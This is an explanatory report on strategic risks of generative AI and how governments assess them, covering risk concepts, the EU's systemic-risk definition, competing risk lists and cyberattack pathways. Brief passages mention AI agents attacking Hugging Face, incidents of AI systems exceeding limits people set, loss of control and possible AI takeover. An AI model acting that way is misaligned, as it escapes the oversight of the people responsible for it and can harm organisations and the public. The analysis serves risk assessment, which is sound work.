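# Strategic risks of generative AI to states and societies, and how to assess them

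## What generative AI is and what a national risk assessment does

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) is software that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code on request, and that can also take actions when people connect it to other software. It reached the general public in late 2022, when the American company OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT. Within a year, governments were studying its strategic risks, meaning risks of harm to a whole state or society, or to relations between states. One example is a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals. A strategic risk assessment is a systematic estimate of how likely such harms are and how bad they would be, so that a government can decide what to deal with first.

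### From chatbots to agents

Most of these systems use a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. To build a text model, developers feed the network an enormous quantity of writing and repeatedly adjust the values so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of each text. A network that does this well enough can answer a question by predicting the text that follows it. Developers then train the network further, using people's ratings of its answers. In mathematics and programming, they also use software to check whether an answer was right, and the training reinforces whatever produced it. This last method, reinforcement learning, has driven much of the progress in code and mathematics but is hard to apply where nobody can quickly check success, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on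 Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. That is one reason the same model can be superb at one job and poor at another that looks easier.

A chatbot stops once it has returned its answer. An AI agent is the same kind of model inside a program that carries out what the model writes. If someone asks an agent to book a clinic appointment, the program sends the model the request, a list of available tools, such as a web browser and a calendar, and a screenshot. The model returns an instruction, such as clicking a button. The program clicks and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that the job is finished or a person steps in. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, lists everyday uses including filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar.

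A chatbot's false answer does harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it, whereas an agent can do harm directly, for example by mistakenly deleting a file or sending a payment to the wrong account. An agent can also start other agents and give each one part of the job, so one person's instruction can set hundreds of them working.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, released its model Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable 5.2 topped the independent Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. Anthropic claims that the model, starting from an empty folder, directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a working operating system for a laptop, according to Hindustan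 Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. Outside testers found plain weaknesses in the same month. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had models design new tests for its researchers, who judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in a test of factual reliability with a score of only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

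### Risk, with a flood as the example

Planners define risk as the likelihood that something harmful will happen in a given period, combined with the impact if it does. For a town beside a river, the hazard, or potential source of damage, is the river rising over its flood wall. Engineers might put the likelihood of that at 1 in 100 in any year. Exposure is what the flood could reach, say 2,000 houses on low ground. Vulnerability is how badly the water would damage those houses. If half of them have raised floors and stay dry, and the water does £40,000 of damage to each of the others, the impact is 1,000 × £40,000, or £40 million. Multiplying that by the likelihood gives an expected loss of £400,000 a year.

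Separating these factors shows where a town can act. It can lower the likelihood by building a higher wall, limit exposure by refusing permission for new houses on the low ground, and reduce vulnerability by paying people to raise their floors. But the single figure of £400,000 leaves out how the losses are spread over time. A town can budget for losing that sum every year, but it needs outside help if it loses £40 million in one night. National assessments such as the UK's National Risk Register therefore tend to show likelihood and impact separately.

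The remaining idea is uncertainty, or how far anyone should trust the other five. Suppose the town has kept records for 40 years and the river has never topped the wall. If the true likelihood of a flood in any year were 1 in 50, the town would have had about a 45% chance of 40 dry years; if it were 1 in 200, about 82%. We cannot tell from these records which likelihood is right, yet the expected loss is £800,000 a year in the first case and £200,000 in the second.

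The same framework applies to AI, though imperfectly. For a cyberattack, the hazard is an attacker equipped with a capable model. The exposure is the hospitals, banks and power companies that the attacker can reach over the internet, and their vulnerability depends on how many run software with known flaws and how fast they can recover. The fit is imperfect because an attacker, unlike a river, searches for the weakest point in the defences. There are also no decades of records to draw on, since the AI systems may be only a few weeks old.

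*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, distinguishes the two words more sharply. It describes uncertainty as something that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve, and in deep uncertainty even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. That seems too strong for some AI questions, because testing a model does reduce doubt about what it can do. It is about right for others, such as who will control the leading systems in 2030.

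A dispute from November 2026 shows how uncertain even the present can be. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

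In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that on real work inside AI companies, models reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upward. Extrapolations from the best-known test results give lengths 41 and 33 times as great. Naam acknowledges that part of this gap arises because METR times its tasks with generally skilled programmers, while a person who knows the particular field may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold correction would still leave a gap of three or four times. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. An official who has to judge what attackers' tools will be able to do in 2028 can therefore start from task lengths of hours or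 of minutes, and has good reason to record both.

### Who makes the assessments

Governments make national risk assessments to decide on laws, spending and emergency plans. The Government Office for Science wrote its five scenarios for policy teams across Whitehall, who can test a draft policy against each imagined future and change it if it fails in one. The office worked with the AI Security Institute, the British state body that tests advanced models.

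Intelligence services have the narrower task of judging what a particular foreign state or armed group intends and is able to do. Ministers use these judgements to decide whom to warn, what to defend and where to look next. Much of the evidence is secret, so outsiders can rarely check the reasoning.

Research institutes have more varied customers. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is an American organisation chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The second half of its *Generative AI* is a series of memoranda to senior officials. SCSP advised the President and Congress on keeping a technological lead, and sent the Department of Defense a proposal for a unit to run experiments. METR's work helps people decide whether to believe what a developer claims about its own systems. Its weak point is access, which, as Mother Jones points out, depends on the policies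 of the companies METR examines.

Developers assess their own models to decide whether to release them, to whom and with what protections. They know these models better than anyone else does, but they also have a commercial interest in selling them. OpenAI's top two levels for dangerous capabilities are High and Critical. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for AI self-improvement and for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI applied what it describes as its strongest safeguards yet. PYMNTS reports that the company also restricted a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers.

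### From the reports of 2023 to the agents of 2026

The first wave of strategic assessments came within a few months. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, and another British government paper forecast the risks as far as 2025. SCSP published its assessment in September. In November, the UK held its AI Safety Summit and announced a state institute to test the most advanced models. In December, Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) published *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute.

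SCSP wrote with China in mind. It compared the state of the world with the years before the First World War, and it wanted the United States both to lead in generative AI and to avoid an arms race over it, two aims that conflict. It modelled its work on a 1950s project in which Henry Kissinger set out American choices for dealing with the Soviet Union. The British office wrote in response to a more practical problem. People outside the companies could not tell what the next models would do, and experts disagreed on how to measure progress. Its researchers also noted that companies had a commercial interest in making their models look powerful.

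These documents mostly described dangers from AI that produces content, such as false news, fake images, cloned voices, fraud and help with writing malicious code. AI agents existed but barely worked. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* mentions an early one, AutoGPT, which frequently got stuck in a loop, and notes that claims it had built an app were hard to verify. According to the paper, agents would need better accuracy, planning, memory and self-correction to do more than basic work unsupervised. The paper also reports that there was too little evidence to rule out AI threatening human existence, and that many experts considered this highly unlikely.

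By June 2026 the Government Office for Science was describing a shift from passive chatbots to increasingly autonomous agents. It cited METR's estimate that the length of software task a leading model can complete about half the time had risen from around four minutes to 12 hours by February 2026, but cautioned that this did not imply the same independence in other kinds of work. The Chinese firm DeepSeek had released a strong model in January 2025 that cost a fraction as much to train as Western models, and American policy had turned from safety towards growth. Deepfakes persisted, but the office's short list of serious harms now covered AI-enabled cyberattacks, the misuse of scientific capabilities, AI systems operating outside human control and people's dependence on AI.

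In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent on safety was already growing and rose faster after the company's response. By November, some well-placed people were talking about the possibility of catastrophe within months. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones, which collected such statements, treats that timing as an outlier even among those who fear extreme risks from AI, most of whom think in terms of a few years.

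### The steps of an assessment

The work runs roughly in the following order, although assessors often go back a step when new evidence arrives.

1. Decide which risks are strategic and which are narrower harms, confined to particular people or firms however serious they are for them.
2. Trace the risk pathway, the chain of steps from an AI capability to national harm. Cyberattack is a good case to learn on.
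3. Measure uplift, which is how much better someone does a task with AI than with the other means available. For biological weapons nearly everything turns on this.
4. Estimate effects on public opinion and elections, where a persuasive message is easy to produce and its influence on a vote is hard to detect.
5. Assess the risks that arise between states, including those that need no malicious user and no malfunction.
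6. Assess slow changes in jobs, power and human judgement, which have no single moment of onset.
7. Learn from incidents in which AI systems exceeded the limits that people had set for them.
8. Ask experts for probabilities where records and experiments run out.
9. Score the risks for likelihood and impact, and rank them.
10. Plan with scenarios where the probabilities are too weak to rely on, and check earlier assessments against what happened.

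## Telling strategic risks from narrower harms

An assessor first has to decide which risks to include. If a caller with a cloned voice tricks a company out of £20 million, the company may go bankrupt, but the army, the courts and the banks carry on as before. If fake recordings convince half the voters that officials rigged an election, the new government may struggle to govern, even though nobody has lost any money. The amount of damage therefore cannot be the only test. Analysts use some mixture of five tests, often without saying what the mixture is.

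### Five tests for a strategic risk

The simplest test is the size of the harm, counted in deaths, injuries or money. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) deals only with catastrophes, so it sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption to the world's social and political order. National planners use far lower thresholds, and the UK's risk register has its own. How serious a loss is also depends on the country. Losing £1 billion would be minor for the United States but serious for Malta.

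Security researchers care more about damage to a function of the state, such as defence, public order, legitimate government or a working economy. Janjeva and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), describe how even a crime against individual children could cause such damage. AI-generated images of child sexual abuse make it hard for police to tell which pictures show a real child in danger. Officers may search for children who have not been harmed and miss others who need help. In the worst case, the public loses confidence that the police can deal with a very serious crime. The crime is grave either way, but it would be a strategic risk on this test only if it led to that loss of confidence.

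A harm can also count as strategic because it spreads from one sector to others. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers linked to a joint project with the Future of Life Institute, applies this test to cyberattacks. It warns that even a limited attack can spread through connected systems and disrupt critical infrastructure. If attackers shut down a card payment processor, for example, shops lose sales within minutes and petrol stations may have to turn drivers away.

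Reversibility matters because a country can recover from some large losses but not from some smaller ones. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide, drafted by independent experts, to help AI developers comply with EU law. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most capable models and is available online from the Future of Life Institute, gives extra weight to harms that would take extraordinary effort, money or time to repair, or that nobody could repair.

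The remaining test is whether a risk affects relations between states. The Federation of American Scientists applies it to armed forces using AI tools in a crisis, when one side's misreading could start a war that neither wanted. SCSP built most of its 2023 assessment around rivalry with China. Chin lists geopolitical risk among six catastrophic risks to model. Analysts of consumer protection or employment rarely use this test, which is one reason their lists of risks are so different.

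### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, legally defines "systemic risks", which companies that develop the most capable models have to assess and reduce. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* that the phrase has another meaning in finance, where it usually refers to the collapse of a whole financial system through linked failures. The Act's definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions, has several parts, and a risk has to satisfy all of them.

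The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do a wide range of tasks competently. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises whenever a company releases a more advanced one.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code read "specific to" strictly. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. But the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). The chairs cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that mark within a few years. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute copy, they urge the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks at the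 frontier of what AI can do.

Under their reading, a risk can, oddly, drop out of the definition as it grows. Suppose that in one year only the best models can imitate a voice from ten seconds of speech, and that two years later any phone can do it. Far more criminals can now use the technique, so the risk has grown, but it no longer counts because it is not specific to the most advanced models.

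The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", meaning the EU's single market. The Act gives no figure for "significant". It refers to the market because it mainly regulates products that companies sell or use in the EU. The impact can come from the model's reach, roughly the number of people and businesses that use it, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

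The harmful effects can be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a company has to consider harms before they occur. The Act defines risk by probability and severity, as planners do, but it does not specify how probable a harm must be to count as reasonably foreseeable, which leaves much to companies' judgement.

Finally, the harm must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", so the spread only has to be possible. The value chain runs from the developer of a model, through the firms that build products on it, to the people who use those products. If a model tends to invent medical facts, the same fault can turn up in a hospital's note-taking software, an insurer's claims system and a pharmacy's chatbot on the same day.

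Of the five tests, the EU's definition covers size, spread and, through public security, part of the function test. It leaves out reversibility, which the Code includes as one of six contributing characteristics. These help a company judge a risk, but a risk need not have them. The six also include speed, the power to set off further risks, and asymmetry, where a few people can do damage out of proportion to their number. Neither text covers relations between states, and the Act exempts AI systems that serve only military purposes. A defence ministry that used the EU's definition would therefore miss some of the risks it most needs to assess.

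### Sorting risks by cause, timing and novelty

A government also needs to know what would cause a harm, because the remedy depends on the cause. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post by Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, describes the two usual categories: misuse, in which somebody uses an AI system for a malicious purpose, and accidents, in which the system behaves in a way nobody intended. Police and access controls help against misuse, and testing helps against accidents.

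Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) added a third heading, structure, because some risks, such as AI destabilising nuclear deterrence, can fit neither of the usual two, according to GovAI's summary of the paper. If better AI let one country find another's missile submarines, the second country might keep its missiles ready to fire at shorter notice for fear of losing them in a surprise attack. War by mistake would then be more likely, even though every machine had worked as its designers intended and no criminal had been involved. To find a structural risk, an analyst looks at how AI changes people's choices, for example by rewarding whoever acts first or by making the safer product too slow to compete.

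Negligence is harder to place. A company that releases a model without testing it intends no harm, but calling the result an "accident" can sound like an excuse. People argued about this under the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk). The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents and people still blame Boeing for them. He seems right about ordinary usage. In an assessment, it is safer to record malice, incompetence and incentives separately, since a real disaster often involves all three. For example, thieves may break into a hospital's computers because the hospital neglected its updates for lack of money.

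Chin goes further and describes each risk along seven dimensions. These include whether anyone intended the harm, whether the AI succeeded at something bad or failed at something good, and whether the damage is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one. If AI put millions of people out of work, the unemployment would be a first-order effect and the resulting political unrest a second-order one. With this method, a mixed case doesn't have to fit a single category, but the ratings still depend on judgement. Chin rates the reach of chemical, biological and nuclear risks as "internalized", which the paper defines as mostly confined to those directly involved in the activity. This rating is hard to reconcile with the ability of a pathogen to infect uninvolved people on the other side of the world.

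British planners also divide risks by timing. An acute risk is a distinct event that needs an emergency response, such as an attack on the power grid. A chronic risk builds up over years with no single starting point, such as a slow decline in people's ability to check what a machine tells them. The UK publishes a separate Chronic Risks Analysis for these. Planners need the distinction because ambulances and spare generators help only with acute risks. The same subject can include both kinds. Chin, for instance, models sudden and gradual loss of control over AI as two separate risks.

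In a 2023 CETaS study, Janjeva and colleagues concluded that generative AI mostly amplifies old risks rather than creating new ones. Fraud and disinformation existed long before chatbots, and AI makes them faster and larger. The researchers hoped this conclusion would calm what they saw as unwarranted hysteria about unprecedented threats. Their main exception was cyberattacks. They worried that, in the longer term, AI might produce types of attack that even the best human attackers had never thought of.

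This is a useful corrective, but an existing risk that AI amplifies can still be serious. Forgery is an old crime, yet if a machine let everyone print perfect banknotes at home, the currency would collapse. The CETaS researchers make a milder version of this point about political disinformation, whose greater speed and scale expose more of the population to it than before.

### Four cases

The tests come apart once we apply them to particular events. The following four cases are invented.

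- A caller with a cloned voice pretends to be the finance director of an engineering firm and persuades an employee to transfer £20 million.
- Large employers across the country use the same AI tool to reject job applications. It handles 3 million a year, of which 300,000 come from one ethnic minority. The tool wrongly rejects 10% of these and 5% of all the others, so the minority suffers 15,000 more wrongful rejections a year than it would at the general rate.
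- Criminals use an AI agent to lock the computers of six hospitals in one region for nine days. Twelve patients die because ambulances have to take them further.
- A foreign intelligence service publishes fake articles, photographs and recordings every day for a year before an election. The winner leads by one percentage point, and nobody can establish whether the fakes made the difference.

| Test or division | Voice-clone fraud | Biased hiring tool | Attack on hospitals | Fake election content |
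|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Small for the country | Large | Moderate | Unknown |
| Function of the state | No damage | Little direct damage | Damage to emergency care in one region | Possible damage to legitimate government |
| Spread across sectors | None | Many kinds of employer | Limited, unless other services share the same software | Media, parties and the whole electorate |
| Reversibility | Money partly recoverable | Easy to fix the tool, hard to repair careers | Computers recover, the dead do not | Doubtful |
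| Relations between states | No effect | No effect | Depends on who attacked | Serious effect |
| EU systemic risk | No | Probably not | Depends on whether it took a leading model | Depends on whether it took a leading model |
| Cause | Misuse | Accident, perhaps negligence | Misuse, helped by neglect | Misuse |
| Timing | Acute | Chronic | Acute | Chronic, with a crisis at the vote |
| Novelty | Amplified | Amplified | Amplified | Amplified |

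The voice-clone fraud fails every test of importance, so it is a narrower harm, though a ruinous one for the firm. The technique is also less certain to work than the headlines suggest. Some of the people Janjeva and colleagues interviewed considered voice cloning a solved problem. Another thought it would work on someone in distress who believes they recognise a relative, but was much less sure it would fool a listener who examines the recording carefully.

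An assessor who looks only at numbers will rank the hiring tool above the hospital attack. The tool harms over a thousand times as many people as the attack kills, though far less severely, and it reaches far more organisations. But the country can still defend itself, hold elections and treat its sick while the tool is running, so an assessor who looks only at functions of the state will leave the tool out. That assessor will include the hospital attack, which is smaller but impairs something the state has to provide.

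The fake election content shows the weakness of the size test. It causes no deaths and may change no votes, but it still passes the function test if a large part of the public stops accepting the result. It also shows how a chronic risk can end in an acute one. Videos with AI-generated voices of politicians circulated online before the Slovak election of September 2023. CETaS treats the last hours or days before a vote as the most dangerous time, because fact-checkers may not be able to respond before people vote.

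In the EU row, the results depend almost entirely on the first clause of the definition. The hospital attack kills twelve people either way, but it counts if it required one of the world's best models and may not count if an old free model was enough. The biased recruitment tool falls outside this definition but is still regulated, because EU law has separate rules for "high-risk" systems that cover such tools. All four cases are "amplified", so that division does not help an assessor choose between them.

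No formula will remove these disagreements, but the function test seems the best one to apply first, with size as a check on it. The assessor should apply it to the reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the risk, as well as to the actual incident. An attack that closes six hospitals in one region may be a narrower harm. If every hospital in the country uses the same software, the same method of attack could close hundreds, and the risk is strategic. The hiring tool, as described here, is a grave wrong but not a strategic risk. A similar tool would pose one if, for example, the state used it to decide who gets benefits and a whole community stopped trusting public offices.

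### What the published lists leave out

Several organisations have published lists of risks, and a government that copies one will miss the risks it leaves out. In their CETaS report, Janjeva and colleagues took their three headings, digital, physical and political security, from a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and others on malicious uses of AI. Digital security covers cyberattack, fraud and child sexual abuse material. Physical security covers terrorism and instructions for making weapons, and political security covers election interference and surveillance. These headings do not clearly cover harm that nobody intends. Janjeva and colleagues saw this problem and added a separate discussion of "improper AI adoption", such as putting an unreliable system into a power station for fear of missing out.

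Their evidence came from interviews and focus groups held between June and September 2023. The researchers report more than 50 experts in the summary but 50 participants in the chapter on method. They chose people for their knowledge and then recruited others whom those people suggested, which is quick but tends to bring in experts who already know one another. Disinformation came up most often. Specialists had it on their minds in the summer before a year of many elections, but that doesn't show it was the gravest risk.

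Uuk and colleagues worked from the academic literature instead. Three researchers screened 1,781 documents, kept 86 and drew from them 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of those risks. Their list is the broadest of these. It has headings for the environment and even for harms to animals, but none for crime or for ordinary malfunction, such as an AI system making mistakes in running a power grid. Uuk and colleagues list the categories alphabetically and did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible, so inclusion means only that academics have written about a risk.

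The Federation of American Scientists booklet is a short guide for American policymakers. It covers cyberattack, synthetic media, chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, military escalation, and AI that people may be unable to control. It does not include lost jobs or discrimination among its risks. The booklet analyses a risk as threat, vulnerability and consequence, where threat means who acts and why. This works well for cyberattacks but badly for structural risks, which can arise without anyone intending harm. The booklet itself describes AI risks as emerging from interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure.

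| Risk | CETaS | Uuk and colleagues | Federation of American Scientists | EU Code's four specified risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes, under security | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes, under warfare | Yes | Yes |
| Influence on the public | Yes | Yes, in two categories | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | No heading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conflict between states | Only through the spread of authoritarian technology | Yes, under security | Yes | No |
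| Jobs and the economy | No heading | Yes | No | No |
| Discrimination | No heading | Yes | No | No |
| Fraud | Yes | No heading | No | No |

Another common scheme, which Chin records, divides the risks of advanced AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of scientists, follows this scheme and uses "systemic" for broad social effects, such as those on jobs and human autonomy. A biological weapon made with AI is therefore a systemic risk in EU law but malicious use in the report. Unlike CETaS's headings, the scheme covers malfunctions, but it has no separate heading for conflict between states.

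Lists of strategic risks differ partly because the people who write them hold different beliefs about AI. The Federation of American Scientists describes three camps. People who think AI is mostly hype consider warnings about cyberattacks exaggerated. Those who see it as a normal technology expect defences to catch up over a couple of decades. Those who expect machines far more capable than humans fear uncontrollable attacks in the near future and want drastic regulation. The three camps could therefore rank the same cyberattack on a hospital differently. A ministry that commissions an assessment should ask the assessors which view they hold before reading their ranking.

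### Double counting and mixed categories

A foreign government's attack on a power grid belongs under both *cyberattack* and *conflict between states*. Suppose such an attack has a 2% chance of happening in any year and would cost £10 billion, so the expected loss is £200 million a year. If one team enters it under cyberattack and another under conflict, the total comes to £400 million, double the actual expected loss, and the government may spend too much on protection.

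Overlap between categories is harmless in a catalogue that people only search. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a long catalogue for people who write safety standards, describes its own categories as overlapping. It offers them as an aid to finding relevant risks and leaves readers to choose their own taxonomy. The overlap becomes a problem when someone adds up the entries, because they may count the same risk more than once.

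Mixing causes with outcomes is a subtler mistake. The 13 categories of Uuk and colleagues include "governance", meaning that regulators fail to keep up with AI. That failure could cause other harms on the list. If weak regulation raises the yearly chance of the grid attack from 1% to 2%, the 2% already includes that increase, and a separate entry for governance counts it again. "Irreversible change" describes a quality that many harms could have. Discrimination and fundamental rights have separate entries, although freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right. Uuk and colleagues call the paper a first version and plan to refine the categories.

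An assessor can avoid most of this by writing each risk as a sentence that names who or what causes it, what happens and who suffers. For example, "A foreign state uses an AI agent to disable the power grid, and millions of people lose electricity for a week" is one risk. Chin uses a similar chain of hazard, event and consequence. The list then has one entry for each event. Weak regulation goes in a column of causes, where it can appear beside ten different events without adding to the total. The method works less well for chronic risks, which have no single event. For these, the assessor has to name a change over a stated period, such as a fall in the share of citizens who accept election results between 2026 and 2031.

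### Whether small harms add up to a strategic one

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two types of existential risk from AI, decisive and accumulative. A decisive risk ends in one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a very powerful AI system. An accumulative risk grows out of many smaller disruptions that weaken a society until it can no longer absorb a shock. Uuk and colleagues, including Kasirzadeh, cite her "perfect storm", in which several risks converge and destabilise society. They conclude from their review that systemic risks from AI tend to be cumulative and rarely have a single source.

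If this is right, testing incidents one at a time will exclude exactly the harms that matter. The £20 million fraud fails every test on its own, but five hundred such frauds in a year would cost £10 billion, and the money might be the smaller part of the damage. Companies would stop trusting telephone calls, banks would delay large payments to check them, and honest trade would slow down.

Part of this argument is open to challenge, because harms can be numerous for a long time without threatening a state. Road accidents kill people every day in every large country, and governments survive them because hospitals, insurers and courts have learnt to cope with a steady number. Anyone can also claim that a harm might accumulate, and ministers can't use a list that includes every such harm to decide what to deal with first. The evidence for accumulation is also thin. Uuk and colleagues based their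 conclusion on what academics have argued and did not test whether those arguments were right.

The objection still holds against judging single incidents. An assessor should judge a class of harms over a fixed period, such as all voice-clone fraud over five years. Anyone who calls that class strategic must explain how the frauds would change the behaviour of banks or customers, and name something measurable that would show it happening, such as the share of payments that banks delay. The Federation of American Scientists proposes asking what evidence would change your mind about a risk, and whether it will arrive while there is still a chance to act. The second question is harder for slow harms, because by the time banks are delaying one payment in five, trust may be very difficult to rebuild.

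### Whether a security framing pushes rights aside

Critics can also object that the word "strategic" favours the worries of generals over those of ordinary people. The history of the EU's list partly supports this objection. Before the Code existed, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about four systemic risks drawn from the AI Act. One was harmful bias and discrimination. The others were disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

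The final Code also has four specified risks, but they are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute copy lists non-discrimination among many examples that companies draw on when they look for further risks, and lists discriminatory bias among the model tendencies that might contribute to a risk. A company therefore has to examine cyber offence but has much more freedom in how it treats discrimination as a risk. The requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced models probably explains part of the change, since simple software can discriminate too.

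Defenders of a narrow list can answer that "strategic" describes who has to respond to a risk, not how much it matters morally. An emergency planning unit can provide generators and troops, but these don't help someone unfairly rejected by a biased hiring tool. A regulator or an employment tribunal can do more. On this view, such a tool fits better on the list of a body with the power to ban it.

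The survey by Uuk and colleagues also suggests that protecting against one kind of harm need not weaken protection against another. The experts rated 27 measures against each of the four risks. At least 70% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would reduce risk in all four areas, including discrimination, and at least 62% said the same of independent audits before a model's release. However, the survey collected opinions rather than measuring effects, only 7.9% of the experts came from industry, and the questions assumed that companies would carry out the measures well. Audits will also find bias only if someone tells the auditors to look for it.

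So the defence holds only where another body has the job and the money to do it. If ministers read only the national assessment, the harms it leaves out will tend to have neither a responsible body nor funding. Discrimination can also damage the state itself. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned because its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. The authority had used a risk-scoring algorithm that counted foreign nationality against applicants. An assessor who had classed the algorithm as a narrower harm in 2015 would have missed the risk it posed to the government. The algorithm was not generative AI, but generative AI could cause the same damage in the same way.

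## Tracing a risk from AI capability to national harm, with cyberattack as the example

After writing down a risk, such as "a foreign state uses an AI agent to disable the power grid", an assessor traces the risk pathway, the steps from the AI capability to the harm. The harm occurs only if every step succeeds, so the pathway shows which facts the assessor needs and where a government could prevent the harm. Cyberattack is a good example because people have attacked real networks for decades and testers can try AI models on simulated ones.

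### The seven links

The attack on the grid starts with an actor, here a foreign intelligence service. The actor needs access to an AI model, and the model must be able to help it break into networks. The actor also needs a target within reach, such as a control room whose computers connect to the internet, and the target's defence has to fail. If the attack cuts the power, the outage is the direct damage, and the knock-on damage is whatever stops working as a result, such as water pumps and card payments.

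| Link | Question | Evidence that can fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who would do this, and why? | Intelligence reports, past attacks |
| Access | Which models can the actor use? | Developers' reports of misuse, surveys of free models |
| Capability | What can the model do in an attack? | Tests on simulated networks |
| Target | What could the actor reach? | Scans for exposed systems |
| Defence | How often would defenders stop the attack? | Incident records, exercises on live networks |
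| Direct damage | What would stop working, and for how long? | Past attacks, engineering studies, the cyber scenarios in the UK's risk register |
| Knock-on damage | What else would fail as a result? | Past accidents, maps of which services depend on which |

The capability link also needs a measure of uplift, since a model that only repeats what any hacker can find online adds little.

Precise test results for AI models come out every few weeks, so assessors may describe the capability link in detail and guess at the other links. Official assessments have had trouble with those other links. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticised the guidance that the Department of Homeland Security gave to agencies assessing AI risks to infrastructure. The guidance did not have them fully measure how much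 harm an attack could cause or how likely one was. The department issued a revised template in August 2024, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood.

### From a diagram to probabilities

In Chin's pathway for cyberattack, the hazard is a model with offensive capabilities, the event is an attack, and the consequence could be damaged infrastructure, broken supply chains or a worse conflict between states. Chin expands this into a flowchart that marks where protection could go: limits on the model at the start, stronger cyber defences in the middle, and measures to contain the damage at the end. Drawing the chart is a good way to notice missing steps, but Chin assigns no probabilities, and each chart follows only one of many scenarios.

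Engineers quantify a chain of events with an event tree. The tree begins with an event, such as an attempted break-in, and splits at each later step into success and failure, each with a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that outcome. American nuclear engineers made the method famous in their 1975 Reactor Safety Study.

A fault tree works backward from the outage to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose attackers can black out a region only if they take over the control computers and also stop engineers from switching to manual control. If the chances of these are 2% and 10%, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.2%. When any one of several failures is enough, the chances roughly add up. If each of two suppliers has a 2% chance of letting attackers in, the chance that at least one does is about 4%.

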